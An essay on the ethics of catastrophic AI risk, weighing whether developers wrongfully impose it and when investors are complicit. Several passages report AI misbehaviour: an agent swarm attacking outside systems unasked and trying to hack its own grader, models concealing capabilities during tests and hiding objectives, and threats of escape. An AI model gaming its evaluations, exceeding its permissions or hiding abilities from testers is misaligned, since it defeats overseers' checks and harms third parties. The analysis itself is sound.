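A threshold for each person's chance of death treats the two activities alike. If a one in a million chance is low enough to ignore, the developer may impose it on everyone in the world, although the expected loss is 8,000 lives. We could lower the threshold for risks that fall on more people, but then we would no longer be considering only each individual's complaint. Thresholds also let many small risks add up. If fifty developers each made ten training runs, and each run carried an independent one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe, every run might fall below a threshold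 while the combined chance of catastrophe was nearly 5 per cent.

Frick's ex ante view has a similar limitation, because it involves considering people's claims one at a time. Ella's claim against a one-in-a-million chance of dying is equally weak whether she would die alone or with everyone else. A contractualist could reply that she has more to lose if everyone dies, including her children and anything she hoped to leave behind. That strengthens her claim, but it does not add the other eight billion deaths to it.

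The ex post view gives a stranger result. With separate risks, it is practically certain that somebody will die and so have the strongest possible objection. The chance that anyone will die from the shared risk is only one in a million. If we discount an objection by the chance that anyone will ever have it, the shared risk is much less objectionable than the separate risks, even though only the shared risk could end human history. If we do not discount objections, the view implies that both activities are impermissible, and so is driving.

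None of this helps a developer much if the chance of catastrophe is larger. The lender in the earlier example had read an assessment that put it at one in a thousand. For Ella, that is the same risk as being shot at with the thousand-chamber revolver. Her own objection is enough to demand a very good reason for imposing that risk, and eight billion other people can demand the same. So the disagreement over whether to add up people's claims matters most when the probability is tiny.

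A fair exchange of risks is hard to find when one activity endangers everyone. A fisherman in Peru does not expose an AI developer to any comparable danger. The developer's staff would also die in the catastrophe, which gives them a motive to be careful, but they would be sharing a danger with the fisherman, not exchanging risks with him. Two rival developers may be exchanging risks with each other, but the fisherman has no part in that exchange. He might still gain from the technology, through better medicine for example, and on Hansson's view much would depend on whether he does.

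Exchange also usually relies on most people surviving. Motorists who have not crashed pay, through their insurance premiums, for those who have. If everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid. For the same reason, Nozick's second policy cannot justify a risk of extinction. His third would require payment in advance. Suppose everyone would accept $10 for a one in a million chance of death, and that the price rises in proportion to the risk. A developer would then owe $80 billion for imposing that chance on the whole world, and $80 trillion for a one in a thousand chance. Even if it could pay, anyone who refused the money would not have consented.

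A developer could still, in principle, have a reasonable justification for imposing the risk. If a risky project were the only way to prevent a greater danger to the same people, each of them would have a reason to accept it, much as a patient has a reason to accept a dangerous operation. Faster cures for serious diseases would count for more than cheaper advertising or a higher share price. But the developer would have to justify the risk to people who gain little and never had a say, and show that it could not get most of the benefit with less risk.

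## Is frontier AI development a wrongful imposition of risk?

The case for complicity in endangerment depends on the premise that some AI developers expose people to a risk of catastrophe without adequate justification. To test that premise, we need to know which act is supposed to be wrong. It could be releasing current systems, training the next ones, or pursuing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) at all.

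### Preparing for danger and creating it

Suppose Ben drives to the pub sober, intending to drive home drunk. On the way there, he is no more dangerous than any other careful driver. He is preparing to endanger people but has not yet done so. AI developers can similarly argue that if only systems nobody has built yet could cause a catastrophe, building the present ones has not exposed anyone to that risk.

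This is a fair defence of many past releases. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, the mathematician Olle Häggström asked in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should release it. Häggström accepts that no earlier model had caused a society-wide disaster, and thinks this was mostly because the models were not yet capable enough. OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't prove the release was safe, but a critic who calls it endangerment needs evidence, available at the time, that the model might have been capable of catastrophe. For the earlier GPT-4, Häggström cites OpenAI's own technical report, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without human help. The word "probably" leaves open some risk, but it is weak evidence of a serious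 one.

The defence is weaker for the work that developers were doing in 2026. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading their performance. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and he acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at his own company. The OpenAI incident injured no one and did little economic damage. But the intrusions did harm the owners of those systems, and the developers are responsible for that harm even if their work never causes anything worse.

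The incidents also suggest that a developer can endanger outsiders before it releases a product. Häggström had already made this point, citing METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A company has to run a model to test it, so the test itself can be dangerous.

They are weaker evidence about catastrophe. Amodei believes that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. In September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That would fall short of a catastrophe, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing as systems became more powerful. On his account, the systems of 2026 were not yet capable of the worst outcomes, but their successors might soon be. Similarly, if Ben had scraped two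 parked cars on his way to the pub, people would have reason to doubt his control of the car, even though he hadn't come close to killing anyone.

Developers have begun to treat training itself as dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Delaying training for these reasons would make little sense if models became dangerous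 only on release.

Amodei is especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thinks a limited form has begun across the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling the full form, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". By his standard, a developer that attempted it soon would be acting wrongly.

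A developer might still object that no single step adds much risk. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this problem in a reply to their critics. If danger builds up gradually, a rule against serious risks may never require us to stop in any particular year. They answer that each year's work also makes later work more likely, because society comes to depend on AI and finds it harder to turn back. We should count that effect when we judge this year's work. The risk will also pass any acceptable limit at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

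Their argument shows that preparing to do something dangerous can be wrong, but not that the preparation itself endangers anyone. If Ben drives to the pub every Friday and always drives home drunk, he should not take the car, but the people he passes on the way there are in no special danger. So a charge of catastrophic endangerment is weakest against the release of present systems. It is more plausible against training and testing much more capable ones, because a developer may not know what it has made until it runs the system. Pursuing superintelligence involves planning many such acts, and how wrong it is depends largely on whether the developer would stop.

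### Jumping the bridge

Häggström starts with an example in which you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

Häggström thinks Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, whereas the driver's odds are known. An AI that escaped human control might kill eight billion people, rather than the four who would die in the crash. The driver also asked his passengers, but Altman did not ask the people who would bear the risk.

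The stakes are larger with AI, but so are the possible benefits, as Häggström acknowledges, so the stakes alone don't settle the matter. A useful AI system offers far more than five minutes saved. Ignorance of the odds doesn't always favour caution either, since the true risk may be well under 1 per cent, though a developer that doesn't know the risk can't defend itself by claiming that it is low.

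This is why Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. That seems right if anyone who imposes a risk owes a justification to the people exposed. Carla can object to Ben's driving drunk without proving that he would have hit her.

He thinks the developers have failed to meet this burden because their safety tests have three faults:

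- No finite set of tests can cover everything a model will encounter in use.
- A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.
- Testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

A test can be informative without being conclusive, and even a deceptive system may fail one. Häggström therefore goes too far in concluding that testing is close to useless because it relies on the honesty of the system under test. But passing such tests is weak evidence of safety, and it gets weaker as models become better at recognising when they are being tested.

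He also asks for "meaningful guarantees" that future systems won't kill everyone. If a guarantee means proof, no new technology could provide one. It is more reasonable to demand evidence that independent experts can check, and stronger evidence as the possible harm grows.

The leading developers have publicly acknowledged the danger. Häggström notes that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent, and both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Since they knew of the risk, imposing it was reckless if it was unjustified.

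### The 2 per cent limit

Häggström thinks some probability of catastrophe must be low enough to accept. He would let the taxi driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone, because crossing any street is more dangerous. He considers a threshold of one in a million, which, as before, means 8,000 expected deaths.

That is a terrible toll for a single product, but Häggström does not claim that it makes the risk impermissible. The calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, as Pascal's wager does. Pascal argued that even a slim chance of infinite happiness is worth any finite sacrifice, and decision theorists still disagree about whether to trust such reasoning. Häggström would give the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight but would not let them decide the question.

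The number can be much larger if we include people who would never be born. With 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth, an estimate Häggström takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same one-in-a-million chance yields ten billion expected deaths. Häggström now regards such calculations as an impractical detour, because he believes AI already poses a large enough threat to people alive today.

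His caveat about tiny probabilities does not help a developer whose work carries a risk of a few per cent. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us name our "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction we would accept from continued AI development, and gave his own as 2 per cent. For eight billion people, that means 160 million expected deaths and a one in fifty chance of death for each person. Häggström reports that Aaronson accepts this risk because so much else threatens humanity that the hope of AI saving us is worth the gamble.

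His limit applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against allowing each new model its own 2 per cent, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ. After 34 releases:

0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50

If each of 34 releases carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would be about as likely to be extinct as alive after the last one. Keeping the total risk to 2 per cent would require limiting the risk of each release to about one in 1,700.

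Real releases are not independent. If all 34 models were trained by one method, and that method were either safe or deadly, the total risk might be little more than 2 per cent, and each safe release would be some evidence that the next was safe. But that evidence is weaker if each new model can do things that its predecessors couldn't. A developer that relies on a limit like Aaronson's therefore has to say how much of the total it is using and how much it is leaving for its competitors.

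### What people at risk might gain

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) offers the most developed defence based on benefits. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades, unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

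In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, their yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the chance of immediate extinction is *x*, launching superintelligence now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If safe superintelligence would add only 20 years, the comparison is between 60 years and 40, and the limit falls to about 33 per cent, which is still an enormous risk.

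A developer can also wait and make the system safer, so the arithmetic does not justify launching at once, even if we accept it. Bostrom therefore builds further models that include delay. In many of them, the best policy is to move quickly until a sufficiently capable system exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn the most once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

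By his own figure for daily deaths, about 7.1 million people die in six weeks. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved all of them, a six-week delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of killing eight billion people by more than 0.09 percentage points. For a year's delay, the threshold is about 0.8 percentage points. So a developer that believes waiting a year could reduce a 5 per cent risk to 3 per cent can't cite these deaths to justify going ahead now. At most, the benefits justify the risk that remains after reasonable precautions.

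Bostrom limits the analysis to the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply defends this approach as one component of a more plausible view, not as correct by itself. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the limitation infuriating. He says that most people would not accept a 95 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even a 1 per cent chance, in exchange for a thousand years of life.

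Bostrom allows for some of this caution. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and one of his models gives less weight to each extra year as life gets longer. Häggström's other complaint, that Bostrom never discusses consent, is harder to answer. Surgeons ordinarily need the patient's agreement, even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest. They may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because they cannot ask her, but that exception doesn't cover most of humanity, who are conscious and can be asked.

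The patients would also disagree about the timing. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than the young, healthy and comfortable. A launch that is worth the risk for an 85-year-old with cancer may come years too early for her granddaughter, and the developer cannot launch superintelligence for one without the other. The benefits must also reach people, and a fisherman in Peru gains nothing from a treatment for ageing that he can't afford.

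The people who decide whether to take the risk have interests of their own. Knutsson explains that ethicists of risk think it particularly objectionable to risk other people's lives for one's own profit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. A chief executive's willingness to share the danger is therefore weak evidence that the danger is acceptable to everyone else.

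### If others would build it anyway

Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons why companies press ahead, but he thinks it explains their conduct without excusing it. Like Gardner's arms dealer, a developer that wants to use this reason as a defence has to claim that it takes part to make the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can make the risk very small by making the right choices, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says Anthropic aims to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. It publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and it tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of its practices attracted them. He also considers it infeasible and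 undesirable to stop AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

If a developer's work lowers the overall risk of catastrophe, that is a real justification for it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent without the developer and 8 per cent with it. Its work then makes everyone safer. But if its presence also drives its rivals to hurry and the chance rises to 12 per cent, it has made everyone less safe, however careful it is with its own models.

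Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that good practice can make the risk acceptable, and that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. The industry's history gives this complaint some support. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company increased the number of competitors in the race. This doesn't show that Anthropic has done more harm than good, which would be very hard to measure, but the company is not the best judge of it.

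The defence also can't protect every developer, because they can't all be more careful than the rest. And it justifies a company in moving only as fast as it must to keep the influence that is supposed to make its participation worthwhile.

Blaming rivals' haste is also a weaker defence if the rivals would agree to slow down. In July 2026 the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman replied that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also supported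 the proposal. Companies that all say they want to slow down can't keep blaming each other's haste unless they have seriously tried to reach an agreement.

AI companies have a better excuse when governments obstruct a coordinated slowdown. Amodei points out that companies would find some useful forms of coordination legally difficult without government help. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. But a company that cannot arrange a general slowdown can still delay its own most dangerous work, as Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have done.

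### Permission from the public

Nobody could get eight billion people to agree individually to an AI system. Häggström accepts that if each person had a veto, hardly any large engineering project could go ahead. He also cites Hansson's view that a procedure that doesn't let individuals opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

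The developers partly agree. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In an accompanying post, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. Even earlier, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* held that governments should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

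A developer could reply that it already has democratic permission, since it obeys the law and the elected president of the United States has refused to slow AI down. This reply has some force because companies in a democracy can usually assume they may do what the law allows, and voters who disagree can change the law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. If Congress considered the bill properly and rejected it, developers could make a stronger claim to democratic permission than they can when the government merely tolerates their work.

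Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the people at risk, so a vote by Americans can't authorise that risk for everyone else, just as a car's passengers can't give the driver permission to run over pedestrians. Even a worldwide majority could not authorise every risk. If 60 per cent of the world voted for a 20 per cent risk of extinction in the hope of a longer life, the other 40 per cent would still have a serious complaint. A fair vote would carry much more authority if the risk were small, the benefits were widely shared and no safer route offered most of those benefits.

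Imposing a risk without consent can be permissible, as when someone drives carefully past Carla without asking her. But a developer without consent has to rely entirely on its other reasons for imposing the risk, and those reasons must be stronger when people cannot avoid the danger.

### If the experts disagree

Some AI researchers consider the risk of catastrophe negligible. Häggström's argument depends on three claims: that machines could far surpass humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such machines may pursue goals hostile to ours unless developers prevent it. Someone who rejects any of these claims will think the present danger is much smaller. Häggström himself says the timing is open to reasonable debate.

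There are also serious arguments against the third claim. Rory Svarc points out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other, so AI systems and humans might coexist too. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that countries deter one another because they are roughly equal in power, and we might not be able to deter a superintelligence. But they concede that researchers are still investigating how strongly AI systems would tend to seek power.

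A developer is not reckless if it has studied the evidence carefully and reasonably concludes that the danger is negligible. But disagreement among experts does not by itself justify that conclusion. If nine of ten equally trustworthy experts say the risk is zero and the tenth says it is 5 per cent, a developer that gives each the same weight should estimate the risk at 0.5 per cent. That would be far too high for an airline, and this risk would fall on everyone. To reach a negligible figure, the developer would need good reasons to trust the nine much more than the tenth.

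Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to use this defence in any case. Their leaders have said that AI could escape human control and that development is moving too fast for safety work to keep up. Suppose Ben tells his friends that his brakes may fail. If he then drives them home, he can't defend himself by saying that some mechanics would have passed the car, unless he asked one and had reason to believe her. A developer whose leaders had always sincerely doubted the danger would be in a different position, though it might still be negligent if it had never investigated.

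### When the development would be wrong

The table shows when each of the three acts would be wrongful. In every case, the risk is the one the developer's evidence supports at the time.

| Act | Wrong if | Not wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| **Releasing a present system** | The evidence points to a real chance of catastrophe, and the benefits to those exposed do not justify it. | Careful testing gives good reason to think the system incapable of catastrophe, and the developer has dealt with its lesser dangers. |
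| **Training and testing a more capable system** | The developer goes ahead although it cannot contain the system, or skips precautions that would reduce a serious risk at a reasonable cost. | The developer can contain the system, outsiders can check its evidence, and the risk that remains is small enough for the expected benefits to justify. |
| **Pursuing superintelligence** | The developer would carry on even if it could not make the result safe, or would leave the public no say. | The developer has a credible plan to stop, the public has a real chance to refuse, and people everywhere can expect to share the benefits. |

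A developer could also justify a risk with evidence that its participation reduces the total danger to the people it exposes. It would still have to take any reasonable precaution that did not prevent that reduction.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is the right kind of commitment, but it leaves the company to decide when the condition has been met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes a similar complaint about the six-week delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or can tell when it begins, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because it disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators whose access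 is similar to that of employees. They would make its commitment more credible if they could report their findings and the company or a government had to act on them.

In 2026, frontier developers were building more capable AI systems after failing to keep existing ones within bounds, and they disagreed with their critics mainly about how much to slow down. The available evidence doesn't show that every developer has already endangered humanity. But a developer that trains a much more powerful system before it can contain it, when a few months' work would substantially reduce a serious risk, wrongs the people it exposes to that risk, even if the system turns out to be harmless.

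## What must a financier know and contribute?

Even if an AI developer wrongs people by endangering them, not everyone whose money reached the developer is necessarily complicit. A chip maker, a venture capitalist and a nurse with a pension may all have helped pay for the same training run, but they knew different things, and the developer needed some of them more than others.

### Five grounds for complicity in a risk

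Most theories of complicity start from crimes or harms, but *Analyzing Complicity in Risk* (Busby, 2008) starts from risks that make people angry rather than afraid. People angry about a risk think that somebody does wrong by imposing it, and Busby, a management scientist, argues that we can then call those who help to produce it complicit. He gives five grounds for complicity, roughly from strongest to weakest. The table adds a financial example of each.

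| Ground | What Busby means | Example from AI finance |
|---|---|---|
| **Causation** | Someone helps to produce the risk. This counts most if the risk could not exist without them. | A lender pays for the machines that train a dangerous system. |
| **Choice** | Someone who has alternatives chooses a risky activity. | An investor could buy government bonds but prefers AI shares. |
| **Consent** | Someone agrees to a risk, ideally knowing what it is and under no pressure. | A buyer reads a developer's warnings and accepts them. |
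| **Benefit** | Someone gains from the activity that produces the risk. | A shareholder collects a dividend. |
| **Participation** | Someone belongs to the group or society that produces the risk. | A nurse belongs to a pension scheme that holds the shares. |

Busby thinks people are more complicit if they know about the risk and are free to act differently. Those who mean to contribute to it are the most complicit, and those who merely know that they are contributing are less so. He discusses a man who supplied a handgun and ammunition to the killers at Columbine High School. The man did not know their plans, and a court convicted him only under a narrow law on gun sales to minors. Busby finds it very hard to believe that the man was morally free of complicity, because anyone can imagine what a gun might do.

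Busby, though, is mainly concerned with the people who bear a risk. In his case study of passenger boats, these are the passengers, who may get drunk, ignore the crew or bring flammable materials on board. He suggests that the more complicit they are in the danger, the more readily a risk manager can question spending money to protect them.

This limits what we can learn about financiers from his list. Choice and consent mostly concern a person's own exposure to risk. An investor who reads the warnings and buys the shares anyway has less right to complain about the danger to herself, but she can't consent on behalf of a fisherman in Peru.

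Benefit is also a weak ground for complicity by itself. A patient cured of cancer by an AI-designed drug has gained from the technology without helping to build it. Busby accepts that this ground is controversial, but thinks it is much stronger when people know that taking the benefit keeps the activity going. In that case they are contributing to the activity, so the ground is really causation. Paying customers contribute in this way too. They supplied Anthropic with $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), so an investor can fairly point out that she isn't the only one keeping the company in business.

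If participating in a society were enough to make someone complicit, Carla would be complicit in Ben's drive because her society builds roads and sells beer. Busby wants to keep only a "residue" of complicity for such cases, and he concedes that the idea is stretched too far where nobody has done wrong. A charge against financiers must therefore rest mainly on what they caused and what they knew.

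### An early investor and a later one

Busby notices that he has been making two kinds of judgement about his passengers. Someone who buys a ticket for a boat with obvious hazards is already going along with those hazards. Busby describes the case of a passenger who is sober now but might get drunk on board as "more a risk of complicity than complicity in a risk", because that passenger would be complicit only if he got drunk.

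The distinction is useful for investors. Suppose Dan buys a stake in a small AI company in 2021, when its models can do little damage. In 2026 Eve buys new shares in the same company, which by then is training systems it may not be able to contain.

When Dan pays, the company is not endangering anyone, so he is not yet complicit, but he risks becoming so. On the third view, taking that risk may already be wrong if he has good reason to expect the company to endanger people. Otherwise, his complicity depends on whether the company later uses his money to endanger them and on what he could have foreseen in 2021. What he learns in 2026 can't make his earlier payment a knowing contribution, but it bears on how he votes his shares and whether he invests in the next funding round.

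Eve's position is closer to Dan's than it looks. She can't have contributed to training runs that finished before she paid, so strictly speaking she too is only at risk of complicity until the company spends her money or relies on it. But her company has publicly said that it will build more powerful systems, and it has already shown how it works. It will very probably do the same again on a larger scale, whereas Dan's company might have become almost anything.

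Whether Eve contributes at all depends on who gets her money. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was for 980 million shares at $83 each. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, the company sold 956.35 million shares and its co-founders sold the rest. The founders' shares brought in almost $2 billion, none of which went to the company. Anyone who bought on the stock exchange the next day, when trading opened at $111.50, was also paying another shareholder. Such buyers still help a little, because a high share price lets a company raise more money per new share and pay its staff in stock. But they are more like Busby's beneficiaries than lenders who pay for machines.

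### What investors have been told

American companies must describe the risks to investors before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Its warnings were unusually stark:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes some people inside the company share.
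- Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Because models now contribute to the company's own research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).
- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend.
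- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic added that it tries to reduce such risks but could give "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

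Companies routinely list every risk they can think of, but Anthropic's list is exceptionally long, which gives an investor some reason not to dismiss it as routine. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

A long risk disclosure is not necessarily a candid one. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote at length about risks to investors but said little about the dangers to everyone else. The form of an IPO filing encourages this focus. For example, Anthropic wrote that models outrunning their safeguards could "adversely affect our business". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the company played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment as a fairly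 ordinary problem.

Someone who read the filing learned that the developer itself thinks a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is or which future model might cause it. She could find a number in Amodei's public estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, but that estimate concerns AI in general, not the next training run. She may also have seen the news in September that a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that one of his colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent.

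Developers also publish safety assessments of particular models, such as OpenAI's report on GPT-4. These are more specific than a prospectus, but they describe existing models, while a new investor is mostly funding later ones.

The agreements that define shareholders' rights show who controls a company. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore know in advance that they can't outvote the founders if they later think a project is too dangerous.

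There is no public equivalent for OpenAI, which submitted its draft IPO filing confidentially in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). By November it was looking to list in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). A critic who accuses OpenAI's backers of knowing about the danger has to rely on its leaders' public statements and on whatever the backers learned in private.

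### Knowing the facts and judging the risk

Ana could be mistaken about Ben in two ways. She might believe he has had one small beer when he has had eight. Or she might know how drunk he is, accept that he has a one in fifty chance of hitting somebody, and think that getting him home justifies the risk. In the first case she lacks knowledge that she needs to be a knowing accomplice. In the second she has that knowledge and only disagrees with the rest of us about whether the risk is justified, and few people would excuse her for that.

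A financier who knows the facts that make a developer's risk unjustified should likewise not also have to believe that it is unjustified to be complicit. Otherwise investors could protect themselves by never thinking about it, and the most callous would be the hardest to blame. Lepora and Goodin's conditions also cover most investors who had the facts but never asked whether the risk was justified. The conditions ask for more in one respect, since a contributor must know that the other person is acting wrongly, but they also count people who are culpable for not knowing.

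An investor who asked whether the risk was justified and got the answer wrong deserves more sympathy than one who never asked. Thoughtful people defend taking risks to develop AI, whereas hardly anyone defends drunk driving. She might work through arithmetic like Bostrom's and honestly conclude that the people at risk stand to gain more than they lose. If she is mistaken, she still contributes to a wrong, but she may deserve little blame for it. Her reasons would have to concern the people exposed, not her own return, and they would have to fit the developer she is funding. An argument that humanity should accept some risk for the sake of superintelligence does not justify a company in skipping a precaution it could easily take.

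The financier therefore needs to know roughly three things: that there is a serious chance of catastrophe, that the developer may be unable to contain what it builds, and that the developer is neglecting something that would reduce the danger. Anthropic disclosed the first two, at least in outline, but gave no probabilities. On the third, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety work "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran). Yet on thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on continuing to develop the "most advanced and capable AI models". *"AI 위험해도 계속 개발" 무책임한 앤트로픽 투자보고서*, a critical Korean article in OhmyNews, calls that sentence the most dangerous in the document.

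Anyone who had read all this knew most of the facts critics rely on. She could still reasonably doubt whether Anthropic would make anyone safer by slowing down alone. If its rivals took the lead, the delay might achieve very little, and she could think the company right to wait for the others to slow down too.

Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for members of the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Few of them probably studied the 335-page filing, and many will have read none of it. Busby holds that ignorance makes people less complicit, but that wilful ignorance does so to a lesser degree. He cites Albert Speer, the Nazi minister, who said he had chosen not to know about the extermination camps and called this just as bad as knowing.

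Ignorance is normally wilful only if the person suspects something and avoids finding out. A teacher who buys five shares through an app because she likes the chatbot probably suspects nothing. A fund manager who skips the risk section to avoid learning what it says does not have that excuse. Nvidia, which arranged to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering, would have even more difficulty pleading ignorance, because it is investing enough to be able to ask questions and, as a maker of AI chips, knows enough to understand the answers.

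### The whole risk or the added risk

Now suppose that a financier knows all she needs to know. A developer is raising money for a system that carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the developer will fall short without her money and succeed with it. The risk she adds is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is 80,000 expected deaths, compared with 80 million from the developer's own risk. The table shows how the added risk shrinks as her money becomes less likely to be decisive.

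| Chance that her money makes the system possible | Added chance of catastrophe | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |

Does she answer for the 1 per cent or only for the increment? It depends on what we are asking.

The financier is complicit in the developer's act of imposing a 1 per cent risk on everyone. Similarly, a getaway driver is an accomplice to the whole bank robbery, not just the part that depended on him. She may still be less blameworthy than the developer, because a small contribution to a terrible wrong can deserve less blame than a large one.

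If she is deciding whether to invest, the increment is more useful, because it measures the danger she would create. An increment of 80,000 expected deaths is enormous. Even the smallest figure in the table, which might fit someone with a single share, equals an 8 per cent chance of killing one person, which is a large risk to impose for the profit on a share.

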